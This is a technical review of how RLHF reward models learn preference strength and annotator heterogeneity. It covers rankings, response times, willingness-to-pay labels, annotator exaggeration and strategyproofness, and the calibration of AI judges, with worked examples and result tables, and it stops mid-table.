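Rankings are more useful for detecting differences between annotators. Suppose half of all annotators prefer warm answers and the other half prefer blunt ones, equally strongly. The chance that a randomly chosen annotator picks the warmer answer is

½ · sigmoid(D) + ½ · sigmoid(−D) = ½

for every pair, whatever the size of D. Anonymous choices would look the same if nobody cared about tone. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use this argument to prove that pairwise choices can't identify hidden types of annotator when each person makes only one choice, however many people take part.

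Uneven splits cause the same problem. If 60% prefer warmth and 40% prefer bluntness, their choices look exactly as if 20% preferred warmth and 80% picked at random, because opposite preferences cancel out.

A choice among three options can tell these populations apart. Suppose the first group values a warm answer 2 units more than a neutral one, and a neutral answer 2 units more than a blunt one, while the second group has the opposite preferences. Both populations in the table then split evenly on every pair.

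| Population | Picks warm | Picks neutral | Picks blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposing groups of equal size | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Nobody cares about tone | 33% | 33% | 33% |

A 2012 economics paper by Fox and colleagues proved that choices among three or more options can determine the whole distribution of tastes in a population. One choice per person is enough if there are unlimited people. Chidambaram and colleagues apply this theorem to RLHF. The theorem assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as warmth and length, that these features vary enough across responses, and that people's weights are unrelated to which prompts and responses they see.

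Rankings of three responses may not be enough to identify the types of annotator if each type can give every response an unrelated score. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) proves that rankings of m responses can't always identify k types when k is at least (m + 1)/2, so two types require rankings of at least four responses. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which half the annotators rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. If annotators rank only three responses at a time, the results look the same as if half ranked them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. In both populations, half put A before B and half put C before D. Only rankings of all four responses show whether these are the same half.

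Annotators don't always have to rank every response. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that, with four or more responses, developers can identify two types if annotators name their top two in order and also compare pairs.

These impossibility results rule out a method that works for every possible set of tastes, including unusual ones. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* uses a weaker standard, generic identifiability, which allows exceptions as long as randomly chosen parameters would almost never produce one. The proof by Chidambaram and colleagues relies on such an exception, two groups with exactly opposite scores, so it leaves open whether pairwise choices could separate two groups whose tastes differ in some other way. Separating groups with nearly opposite tastes would still require a lot of data.

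Chidambaram and colleagues tested their idea on simulated people, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each person made one choice from two or three phrases, such as "act wild and crazy". The training method alternated between estimating each person's type and training one model per type. The table shows how accurately the best of these models predicted each personality's choices.

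| Training data | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Types already known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Choices among three improved accuracy for the opposing personalities, as the theory predicts, but it stayed far below the models' accuracy when the types were known. A choice among three also contains more information than a choice between two, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to hidden types.

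In a similar simulation, Li and colleagues found that with pairwise data, sorting annotators into three or four types worked no better than guessing. They lengthened short rankings by generating extra responses with an unaligned language model and placing them last. This makes the types identifiable under their assumptions, and their method sorted rankings into groups much better than the baselines did. However, placing the extra responses last is a guess, and when Li and colleagues checked it with a trained ranking model, up to 19% of them didn't belong below the existing responses.

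Recording who made each choice may be simpler, because annotators with a real preference tend to favor the same tone on similar pairs. But learning all of each person's tastes takes many comparisons, and Chidambaram and colleagues point out that a reward with more features requires more of them.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that a better estimator can't replace this information. If choices are anonymous and annotators must pick a side, it's impossible to tell from the data whether disagreement reflects lasting differences between people or arbitrary picks by people with no preference. The paper considers two ways to collect more information: asking the same annotator again and letting annotators abstain.

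Hidden groups also affect preference strength. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous choices can't determine the average reward across people. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A by 2 and 40% prefer B by 4. A wins 54% of the choices, although B's average reward is 0.4 higher.

### Why strong preferences are fast

People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists often explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person comparing A and B accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches h, and they pick A, or −h, and they pick B. Suppose the evidence drifts toward the better response at a rate equal to the reward gap D, with random fluctuations of size s. Then

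P(A over B) = sigmoid(2hD/s²)

average decision time = (h/D) · tanh(hD/s²)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 toward 1 as its input grows. The first formula is Bradley-Terry with a temperature of s²/(2h). Cautious annotators, who wait for more evidence, have a larger h, so they choose more consistently and take longer. The table gives the results for h = 1 and s = 1.

| Reward gap D | Picks the better response | Average decision time |
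|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 seconds |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 seconds |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 seconds |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 seconds |

Response times could help most with distinguishing large gaps, where choice frequencies barely change. When the gap grows from 2 to 4, the choice probability rises by less than 2 percentage points, while the decision time falls by almost half.

Response times can also distinguish a strong preference from a cautious annotator. Suppose one annotator has a gap D of 1 and an h of 2, another has a gap of 2 and an h of 1, and s is 1 for both. Each picks the better response 98% of the time, but the first takes 1.9 seconds on average and the second takes 0.5. This only works if the two annotators have the same s. Doubling D, h and s together changes neither the choices nor the times, so the absolute size of the gap remains unknown.

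The model suits quick decisions better than judgments of long texts, where reading takes most of the time. Annotators may also be more careful when a mistake would matter. On a medical question, for example, they might wait for more evidence and so choose slowly between two answers, even though the difference is important.

In 2024, Shen Li and colleagues used response times and the drift-diffusion model to help an algorithm learn people's preferences. According to *ResponseRank*, their method needs repeated questions or a fixed set of items, which RLHF datasets rarely provide. Some other methods assume that response time relates to preference strength in the same way for everyone, even though some annotators read faster than others.

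### Ranking comparisons instead of responses

*ResponseRank* makes the weaker assumption that faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons. It ranks the comparisons in each group by strength and trains the reward model to reproduce the ranking. The method also works with other signals of strength, such as agreement between annotators.

Developers first divide the comparisons into groups, called strata, within which the signal should have the same meaning. A stratum might contain one annotator's judgments of texts of similar length, so that differences in reading speed don't count as differences in preference strength. Within each stratum, they write each comparison with the chosen response first and sort the comparisons from fastest to slowest. They then add an artificial last entry, called the anchor, whose reward gap is always zero.

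The loss is the negative logarithm of the ranking's probability under Plackett-Luce, with the reward gap of each comparison in place of the reward of each response. Suppose a stratum has two comparisons, and the model predicts a gap of 2 for the faster choice and 1 for the slower one. With the anchor at 0, these are the same numbers as in the three-response example above, so the ranking has a probability of 49% and the loss is 0.72. If the model swapped the two gaps, it would still predict both choices correctly, but the probability would fall to 22% and the loss would rise to 1.53. The anchor also penalizes negative gaps, where the model prefers the rejected response.

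If a stratum has only one comparison, the probability that the comparison ranks above the anchor is e^D / (e^D + 1), or sigmoid(D). The loss is then exactly the Bradley-Terry loss, so developers can mix comparisons that have a strength signal with comparisons that don't.

Ranking comparisons by preference strength can show how far apart responses are, which a ranking of the responses alone can't. Suppose an annotator prefers a correct answer to the same answer with a typo, and prefers the answer with the typo to a dangerous one. If the first preference ranks as weaker than the second, the answer with the typo must be closer to the correct answer than to the dangerous one. A stratum can also contain comparisons from different prompts, which helps put a poem and a medical answer on the same reward scale. *ResponseRank* cites a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet, which implies that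 enough rankings of this kind determine rewards up to an arbitrary zero and unit. In practice, the sizes of the fitted reward differences also depend on how noisy the signal is, because the model assumes a fixed amount of noise in the rankings.

### Did the model learn distances?

Accuracy can't show whether a reward model has learned the sizes of the gaps between rewards. If three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 3, a model that scores them 1, 2 and 300 is 100% accurate. *ResponseRank* therefore introduces the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC), which is the correlation between the absolute sizes of the true and predicted gaps across many random pairs. A value of 1 means the predicted gaps are proportional to the true ones, and 0 means the model has learned nothing about their relative sizes.

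In this example the true gaps are 1, 1 and 2 and the predicted gaps are 1, 298 and 299, so the PDC is only 0.50. A model that scored the responses −1, −2 and −3 would have a PDC of 1 despite getting every choice wrong, so the metric only supplements accuracy. Calculating it exactly requires true rewards, which real preference datasets don't contain.

The researchers could calculate it in simulations because they generated the true rewards. In each of 100 trials per setting, they trained a small network on 50 comparisons with simulated response times. They divided the comparisons into five strata and multiplied the times in each by a random factor to mimic annotators working at different speeds. The table shows the results with all 50 comparisons.

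| Simulated annotators | Accuracy, Bradley-Terry | Accuracy, ResponseRank | PDC, Bradley-Terry | PDC, ResponseRank | PDC, ResponseRank with shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77.7% | 82.1% | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Noisy choices and times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Drift-diffusion | 76.3% | 77.7% | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

ResponseRank did as well as Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. Bradley-Terry also learned something about distances by generalizing between similar pairs.

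When response times were shuffled, the method learned distances much less well than Bradley-Terry, which ignores times. Merging all five strata into one also gave worse results than Bradley-Terry, with a PDC of 0.33 to 0.42. The simulations show that the method can use response times if they reflect preference strength, but they don't show that annotators' times do.

### Three strength signals on real data

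The researchers then trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on MultiPref. The table shows the models' average scores on the RewardBench 2 benchmark over 30 runs.

| Strength signal | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| Agreement between annotators | 55.6% |
| Stated strength | 53.2% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random ranking | 47.7% |

Training with annotator agreement raised the score by 3.0 points and matched the final Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement took four judgments per pair, and the Bradley-Terry model was trained on only one of them. A fairer test would train it on all four judgments or on four times as many pairs.

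The agreement signal also includes stated strength, because a "clear" preference counts twice as much as a "slight" one. A pair scores 0.5 if all four annotators slightly prefer the same response, and 1 if all four clearly prefer it. The 3-point gain therefore doesn't come from agreement alone.

Stated strength by itself added 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). MultiPref has only two strength labels, and the method can rank two comparisons only if their labels differ. The method found no match for about a third of the comparisons, so it trained on those with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

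Response time was no better than a random ranking. The researchers had grouped comparisons by annotator and text length, but the recorded time also included other work, such as rating the responses on several criteria and justifying the choice. This is weak evidence about simpler forms that time only the choice, but it suggests that asking for detailed labels can make response time an unreliable measure of preference strength.

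On held-out MultiPref comparisons, even random rankings beat Bradley-Terry, 72.2% to 70.9%. Bradley-Terry reached 74.2% when training stopped after two passes through the data instead of three, so some of ResponseRank's benefit on this test may come from reduced overfitting. The researchers also tried ResponseRank on simulated control tasks, using the true difference in reward as the signal. The agents generally did better, but many of the differences were within the margin of error.

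### Putting a price on a better answer

Annotators can also give a number directly. In a 2021 robotics paper, Wilde and colleagues had people move a slider to show how strongly they preferred one option. The ends of a slider have no fixed meaning, whereas five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, at least for small amounts.

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five annotators for their willingness to pay. The annotators chose the better of two responses and then gave the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. The pairs came from Anthropic's helpful-harmless data and from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The annotators reported that naming an amount took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing.

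The reward model then learns to predict the amount w:

loss = (D − w)²

The loss is lowest when the reward gap equals the amount annotators would pay. If they would pay $0.05 to remove a typo and $50 to avoid dangerous medical advice, the model learns gaps of 0.05 and 50, even if annotators always choose the better response in both cases. Unlike the margin loss for strength labels, this loss also penalizes a gap that is too large.

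Random noise matters less for money amounts than for choices. If an annotator's answers vary around 5 dollars, the best-fitting gap is still 5, however much they vary. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, training on these amounts always finds the most preferred model, and they show that training on choices alone cannot guarantee this. The proof assumes that the amounts are accurate, that they cover every prompt and response, and that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the annotator.

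Annotators use money differently, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation. Someone who offers 1 and 4 dollars for two improvements then counts the same as someone who offers 10 and 40. This removes the effect of differences in wealth, but also any real difference in how much they care. It would also distort comparisons between topics if one annotator judged only medical answers and another judged only recipes.

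Dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation also lets noise affect the reward scale again. Suppose two annotators value every improvement identically, with a standard deviation of 3 dollars across pairs. One reports these values exactly, while the other adds random errors with a standard deviation of 4 dollars, which raises the standard deviation of the reported amounts to 5 dollars. After the division, an improvement worth 3 dollars to both becomes a gap of 1 for the careful annotator and, on average, 0.6 for the noisy one.

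### How good are the amounts?

The annotators never paid the amounts they stated, but Whitfill and Slocum cite experimental economics research that found no major difference between hypothetical and real payments. If people overstated every amount by the same factor, dividing the amounts by their standard deviation would correct for it. But people might overstate the value of some kinds of improvement more than others, for example by offering a large sum for safer medical advice because that seems the responsible answer. It is also unclear how much an annotator should offer for a better reply to a stranger's question, since the stranger is the one who benefits.

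Five people are too few to represent the public, and each training pair has an amount from only one of them. Whitfill and Slocum report a "congruence" of about 67% between annotators on a small separate set, but don't say whether this refers to the choices or the amounts. Some annotators also used a different unit, comparing each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1, and the dataset combines both kinds of answer.

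Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices, then compared each model's gaps with the amounts for new pairs. The average squared error was 56% lower for the model trained on amounts. They take this as evidence that the amounts contain information that Bradley-Terry misses, which is plausible, but the model trained on amounts had been trained to minimize this error. Testing how well each model's gaps correlate with the amounts would be fairer, because it wouldn't penalize a model for using a different scale.

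### Three experiments with willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum compared DPO, which trains on choices, with a version that fits money amounts using squared error. They started with a problem small enough for annotators to judge whole models. Training had to favor one of two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on choices alone favors whichever model wins on more prompts. Annotators compared the answers to each prompt, gave amounts, and then said which model they preferred overall.

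Training on amounts favored the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where training on amounts was right 92% of the time and training on choices 33%. These figures add up to more than 100% because either answer counts as right if the annotator is indifferent. They imply that annotators were indifferent in 12 of the 48 cases, and that in the other 36, training on amounts was right 32 times and training on choices 4 times.

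This is the most direct evidence that stated amounts help resolve trade-offs between prompts. But the annotators had just put a price on each improvement, so they may have added up their own amounts to decide which model they preferred. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, which makes a favorable result more likely.

In the second experiment, a reward model replaced the human annotators. A 7-billion-parameter language model trained on exact reward gaps reached a 50% higher average reward than one trained only on which response scored higher. After 2,000 training steps, the first model was already ahead of where the second was after more than 14,000. This shows how valuable perfect information about strength could be, but annotators' stated amounts are much noisier. The simulated choices also had no noise, so they contained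 little information about the size of any gap.

The third experiment trained the same language model on the human data. The first five rows of the table show how often each trained model favored the response annotators preferred. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
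|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena Hard win rate against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory. The model trained on amounts wasn't right more often overall, but it did better on the pairs that annotators valued most and worse on style. The evidence is weak, though, because both models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages for style would fit a test with only nine style pairs, where one model got six right and the other got five.

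The results also depended heavily on beta. At 0.1, the value used for the table, the two methods were almost equally accurate on all pairs. At 0.01, the model trained on amounts was right 65% of the time and the model trained on choices 50%. At 0.25, both were right only 34% of the time, well below chance. Accuracy on knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU was nearly the same for both methods.

On Arena Hard, the model trained on money amounts won about 55% more often, a difference of 2.1 percentage points, but it still lost to GPT-4 in most comparisons. If each of the benchmark's 500 prompts counts as one independent win or loss, the difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it could be due to chance.

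## How do exaggeration and overconfidence distort the reward scale?

How much harm an exaggerated or overconfident answer does depends on the answer format and on what the training loss does with it.

### Choices, grades and percentages

When annotators record only which response they prefer, a habit can look like a strong preference. Suppose one annotator in ten always picks the longer response to save time, and the other nine ignore length. On pairs that differ only in length, the nine split evenly, so the longer response wins 55% of the time. Bradley-Terry then learns a reward gap of 0.20, and a policy trained with a beta of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the longer response by 7.4. If a developer fitted a separate model to the choices of the annotator who always picks the longer response, the gap would grow without limit, even though that annotator may not care about length.

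With graded or numeric answers, annotators can overuse the top of the scale. Suppose a reward model fits the numbers 1, 2 and 3 directly, and one annotator answers 3 for everything. Their slight preferences come out three times too large and look the same as their strong ones. If everyone tripled every number, only the units would change. Exaggeration does harm when it is uneven, for example when the person who judges the recipes exaggerates and the person who judges the medical answers doesn't.

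When annotators state their confidence as a percentage, the problem is overconfidence. An annotator who says "95% sure" implies a reward gap of 2.94. If such answers are right only 80% of the time, the gap should be 1.39, so the stated confidence makes it 2.1 times too large. "Right" is easy to define for a factual question, but for a preference it could mean that the annotator would choose the same response again, or that most other people would.

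### The influence of one exaggerated answer

Suppose two annotators find A slightly better (+1 each) and a third finds B slightly better (−1). The average is +0.33. If the third says "much better" instead (−3), the average becomes −0.33, so one overstated answer reverses the result, although the median stays at +1.

The table shows the gap in favor of A that different losses would fit to these three answers.

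| How training uses the answers | All honest | Third annotator exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only (Bradley-Terry) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Squared error, which fits the average | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Absolute error, which fits the median | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scaled loss, weights of 1 and 3 | 0.69 | −0.41 |
| Soft labels of 75% and 95% | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Ordinal regression, thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 3 | 0.37 | −0.09 |
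| Margin loss, margins of 1 and 3 | 1.20 | 1.03 |

The ranking reverses most easily under the scaled loss, because a weight of 3 counts as three votes. Under the margin loss, the gap hardly moves, because one comparison can't push it at a rate above 1, however large its margin. But the margin loss doesn't protect against a majority that exaggerates. If the two annotators who prefer A both say "much better", the gap rises from 1.20 to 3.03.

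These figures are calculated for an isolated pair, not measured. When each pair has only one judgment, a median can only combine judgments across similar pairs that the network groups together.

The median also ignores a sincere −3. The third annotator might have a severe nut allergy, and response A might be a recipe without an allergen warning. In that case, the average gives a better answer than the median. The three numbers are the same whether the third annotator is exaggerating or not, so no loss function can get both cases right.

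### Telling exaggeration from inconsistency

An annotator may say "much better" too often because they apply the label too readily or because their judgments are noisy. Ordinal regression can separate these explanations if each annotator has their own thresholds and temperature. Order the labels from "B much better" to "A much better", and let c_ak be the threshold between label k and the next one for annotator a. Then

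P(label at most k) = sigmoid((c_ak − D) / T_a)

Exaggeration lowers the threshold for choosing "A much better", and inconsistency raises T_a. The table compares three annotators on a close pair and a clear pair.

| Annotator | Top threshold | Temperature | Says "A much better" at D = 1 | Same, at D = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3 | 1 | 12% | 73% |
| Exaggerating | 1 | 1 | 50% | 95% |
| Inconsistent | 3 | 2 | 27% | 62% |

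The exaggerating and inconsistent annotators both use the top label more than the reference does on the close pair, but the inconsistent annotator uses it less than the reference on the clear pair.

The log-odds of the top label equal (D − c)/T, where D is the gap, c the threshold and T the temperature. Between the two pairs, the log-odds rise from −2 to 1 for the reference, from 0 to 3 for the exaggerating annotator, and from −1 to 0.5 for the inconsistent one. The gap grows by 3, and dividing 3 by each rise gives temperatures of 1, 1 and 2. The threshold is the gap at which the log-odds are zero, which is 3 for the reference, 1 for the exaggerating annotator and 3 for the inconsistent one.

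As with annotator temperatures alone, this works only if the annotators share the same rewards, they judge overlapping items, and the unit is fixed. The items also need gaps of different sizes. The method needs a moderate amount of data. If the gaps and the temperature were already known, 20 labels split evenly between the two pairs would give the exaggerating annotator's top threshold with a standard error of about 0.6, enough to distinguish a threshold of 1 from one of 3. The separation is a derived result that the experiments of Afsharrad and colleagues don't test.

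The assumption of shared rewards also hides real differences in how much people care. Suppose an annotator has the usual thresholds and temperature but cares twice as much about everything. The formula gives

sigmoid((c − 2D) / T) = sigmoid((c/2 − D) / (T/2))

The right-hand side describes an annotator with ordinary preferences who is half as noisy and says "much better" at half the usual gap. Both annotators give each label equally often. A model with shared rewards can only represent the second description, so it accounts for stronger feelings as a combination of carefulness and exaggeration.

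### What other corrections remove

A simpler correction is to divide each annotator's answers by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum do with money amounts. They justify this by showing that multiplying a reward function by a constant doesn't change which model is best, but that result assumes one constant for the whole function, and this correction uses a different one for each annotator.

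Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge the risk of normalizing annotators incorrectly. They report that the pooled amounts had a single peak and thin tails after normalization, and take this as a sign that the problem doesn't arise in aggregate. The check is weak, because normalization gives every annotator the same spread whether or not they cared equally.

Whether the division does harm depends on whose preference the model should learn. Whitfill and Slocum assume it is the developer's. In that case, the annotators' job is to report what the developer prefers, and differences in how much they personally care are errors to remove. If the model should reflect its users' interests, those differences are useful information that the division removes.

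Developers can also limit comparisons to answers from the same annotator, as *ResponseRank* does with its strata. Exaggeration then has no effect if it preserves the order of that person's preferences, even if it stretches some gaps more than others. But if an annotator says "much better" every time, there is no order to learn from. The method also can't improve a poor signal, such as response time in the MultiPref data, which had a median correlation of only −0.08 with agreement within individual annotators.

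*Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) adapts equipercentile matching, a method from educational testing, to AI models that grade responses. A model's 90th-percentile score, for example, becomes the 90th-percentile human rating. This corrects any order-preserving distortion and provides a common scale. Applying the method to individual annotators would assume that they all judged similar material. If an annotator used the top label often because they received many lopsided pairs, the method would scale down their real preferences.

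### Exaggerating on purpose

Some annotators might exaggerate to steer the trained model toward what they want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this mathematically. Each annotator receives a fixed set of comparisons, and their reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response. Truthful annotators make noisy Bradley-Terry choices based on their own weights. Strategic annotators choose as if they had different weights, and they care only about how well the final policy does by their true weights. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misrepresenting their weights, whatever the others do.

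In this model, people can exaggerate even when they only make choices. With a reward gap of 1, a truthful annotator picks A 73% of the time. Someone who wants more influence can pick A every time, which looks like a much larger gap.

One of the paper's examples has two annotators and two responses. Response A scores 0.5 on each of two features, such as detail and humor, and response B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on humor. The first annotator values only detail and the second only humor. A method that maximizes total reward picks A, by 1 to 0.75. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike humor as much as they like detail, A's total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75. The method then picks B, which raises the first annotator's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75.

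Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that one strategic annotator can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, that annotator claims to care as much as the model allows about a feature that matters to nobody. Everyone else's preferences are so weak that their combined weight only equals the most one person can claim. If the others cared as much as the model allows, one exaggerator couldn't outweigh them.

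In the worst case, a strategyproof method, meaning one that no annotator can manipulate, achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward with k annotators, or a tenth with ten. The proof turns elections into reward-learning problems and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either let one voter decide or never choose among more than two options. If one of ten annotators decides, they may pick a response that is nearly worthless to the other nine, even though all ten like another response almost as much as their favorite.

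Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that a policy can adjust every feature independently, so that more humor never means less detail. The two responses in the example above don't meet this assumption. The method estimates each annotator's weights separately, takes the median of each weight, and picks the policy that does best under the least favorable weights that fit the data. Under the assumption, no annotator gains by misreporting if the estimates are perfect. With n comparisons per annotator and d features, the possible gain shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

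The bound on how far the policy falls short of the best one contains two terms, proportional to √(d/k) and k·√(d/n). Adding annotators reduces the first and increases the second. If the number of annotators doubled, each would have to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from increasing.

The first term also depends on the proof's assumption that the median of the annotators' weights approaches the average as more annotators join. This is true of symmetric distributions but not in general. If 60% of annotators give a feature a weight of +1 and 40% give it −2, the average is −0.2, but the median stays near +1 however many annotators there are. The method then favors the feature, although total reward would be higher without it. The median fails in the same way in the allergy example.

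### Counting only the direction

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) remove the incentive to exaggerate by counting only which response each person prefers. They also show that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's choices, comes close to doing this. For each choice between two responses, the trained model does as well, on average, as picking a random annotator and following their choice. If annotators choose without noise, nobody can gain by misreporting.

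This doesn't contradict the results of Kleine Buening and colleagues. The methods they show to be manipulable estimate a separate reward for each annotator, so the size of a person's apparent preferences matters. In pooled RLHF, each choice counts once, but annotators whose choices are noisy can still exaggerate somewhat by choosing more consistently. The annotator who picks A 73% of the time contributes a net 0.46 votes for A per comparison, and would contribute 1 by always picking A.

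Pooling also depends on how people use the trained model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a random annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn rival. Voters can manipulate Borda counts by ranking a strong rival to their favorite below an option they like even less. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the same incentive for annotators to misreport their preferences.

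For example, suppose five annotators judge every pair among three responses without noise. Three rank the responses B, A, C from best to worst, and two rank them A, B, C. If all five choose honestly, B's reward is 0.41 higher than A's. If the two who favor A also pick C over B, although they rank C last, A's reward is 0.31 higher than B's.

Wojtowicz and colleagues' guarantee doesn't rule this out, because they evaluate the model on two-way choices like those in the training data. By that measure the two annotators are worse off, since the model would now pick C over B 22% of the time instead of never. But a chatbot trained to produce the single best response would rarely produce C, so the annotators would get A with little risk of getting C.

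Halpern and colleagues note that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, so the trained model ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win. This particular trick then fails, because B still wins both of its contests, three to two. But majority voting also treats a three-to-two split as if it were unanimous.

Counting only which option each person prefers lets a majority with weak preferences override a minority with strong ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss in total welfare can be arbitrarily large in the worst case, where a few people with strong views face a nearly indifferent majority. They then calculated the loss for real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses (from 2,387 annotators). It was limited in all four, because the worst case didn't occur. However, they estimated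 each person's preferences by fitting Bradley-Terry to that person's choices, so someone who cares deeply but chooses inconsistently would look nearly indifferent.

### Do paid annotators have a reason to exaggerate?

Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that annotators might misreport to amplify views they favor, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* treats annotators as strategic once they understand how the system combines their answers. The theorems show what annotators could gain by misreporting, but neither paper measures whether or how often paid annotators do so.

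Contractors probably do little deliberate exaggerating. InstructGPT used about 40 of them, so each supplied about a fortieth of the judgments on average, and a contractor rarely knows which loss the developer uses. Their pay and future work are more likely to depend on speed and passing quality checks. These incentives could still distort the scale. An annotator might choose "much better" to look decisive, or stay near the middle to avoid standing out.

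Unpaid users may have stronger motives to exaggerate than paid annotators, since some want a product to behave in a certain way. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that earlier work on incentives mostly assumes contracted professionals. It proposes showing users responses from two models, one known to be better, and giving less weight to users who don't prefer the better model's responses. This could catch careless users, but it wouldn't catch someone who answers most questions honestly and exaggerates on one political topic.

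Some extreme answers look like inattention rather than strategy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who rated a mild description of animal abuse 100 for harm and a graphic version 6. Someone trying to make a model stricter or more permissive would have pushed both ratings in the same direction. The paper attributes such reversals to annotators not engaging with the content.

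### Do people know how reliable they are?

*LOUC* (2023), a study of crowd labeling, looked at people who decided whether pairs of data items matched. It measured each person's overconfidence as their average stated confidence minus their accuracy. People with higher average confidence tended to be more overconfident. This is partly because confidence is included in the overconfidence measure, but the pattern also means that accuracy didn't rise as much as confidence. Weighting answers by stated confidence would therefore give extra influence to many of the people who overestimate themselves most.

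In theory, an annotator's confidence is useful if it is accurate. The best weight for a yes-or-no answer that is right with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), the same formula that turns a percentage into a reward gap. An annotator who claims 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time therefore gets 2.1 times the weight they should.

Li and Varshney (2017), in *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?*, found that asking workers for their confidence didn't help, even when they were honest and knew their own accuracy. Workers could skip questions and rated their confidence on a few levels. Li and Varshney derived a rule that weights each worker by the number of questions they answered and the crowd's average accuracy, but not by their stated confidence. Confidence could still help estimate that average, but the levels were too coarse to do this well. With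 four levels, the estimate could never exceed 87.5%, the middle of the top level, even when nearly all answers were right.

These results come from theory and simulation, without human participants. The rule also maximizes the average weight given to the correct answer rather than accuracy, so the results don't show that confidence is useless under every rule. They do suggest that letting annotators skip a pair may be more useful than asking how sure they are.

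Confidence levels can also be very unevenly spaced. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), people and an AI judge decided which of two stories was more similar to a third, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. When the AI judge chose 2 or 3, it agreed with people about as often as chance. When it chose 5, for 69 sets of stories, it agreed with them 92.8% of the time. On the log-odds scale, levels 2 and 3 correspond to a gap of about 0 and level 5 to a gap of about 2.6, so treating the five levels as equal steps would wrongly count levels 2 and 3 as moderate preferences.

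### Overconfident AI judges

Developers often replace human annotators with AI judges, language models that compare responses and can output a probability for each verdict. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that the judges' confidence significantly overstated how often they were correct. A reward model trained on these probabilities as soft labels would learn inflated reward gaps.

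The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every stated probability by one number:

corrected probability = sigmoid(log(p/(1 − p)) / T)

With T = 2.1, a stated 75% becomes 63%, 95% becomes 80% and 99% becomes 90%. The correction never changes which of two answers gets the higher probability. Platt scaling also multiplies the log-odds by a fitted number, but then adds a constant.

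Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, argue that a judge should predict the share of people who would prefer each response. They trained two small models with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where p is the model's probability that B is better and y is 1 if the annotator picked B and 0 otherwise. If 80% of annotators pick B, a prediction of 80% gets an average reward of 0.84 and a prediction of 95% gets 0.82, so overconfidence lowers the reward. The method needs only one vote per pair. With the same total number of votes, using it on 50,000 pairs with one vote each worked better than ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each.

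The table compares this method with two simpler ones. Calibration error is the average difference between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

| Method | Calibration error, Gemma | Same, Qwen | Same verdict after swapping the responses, Gemma | Same, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the judge for a probability | 0.118 | 0.185 | 73% | 50% |
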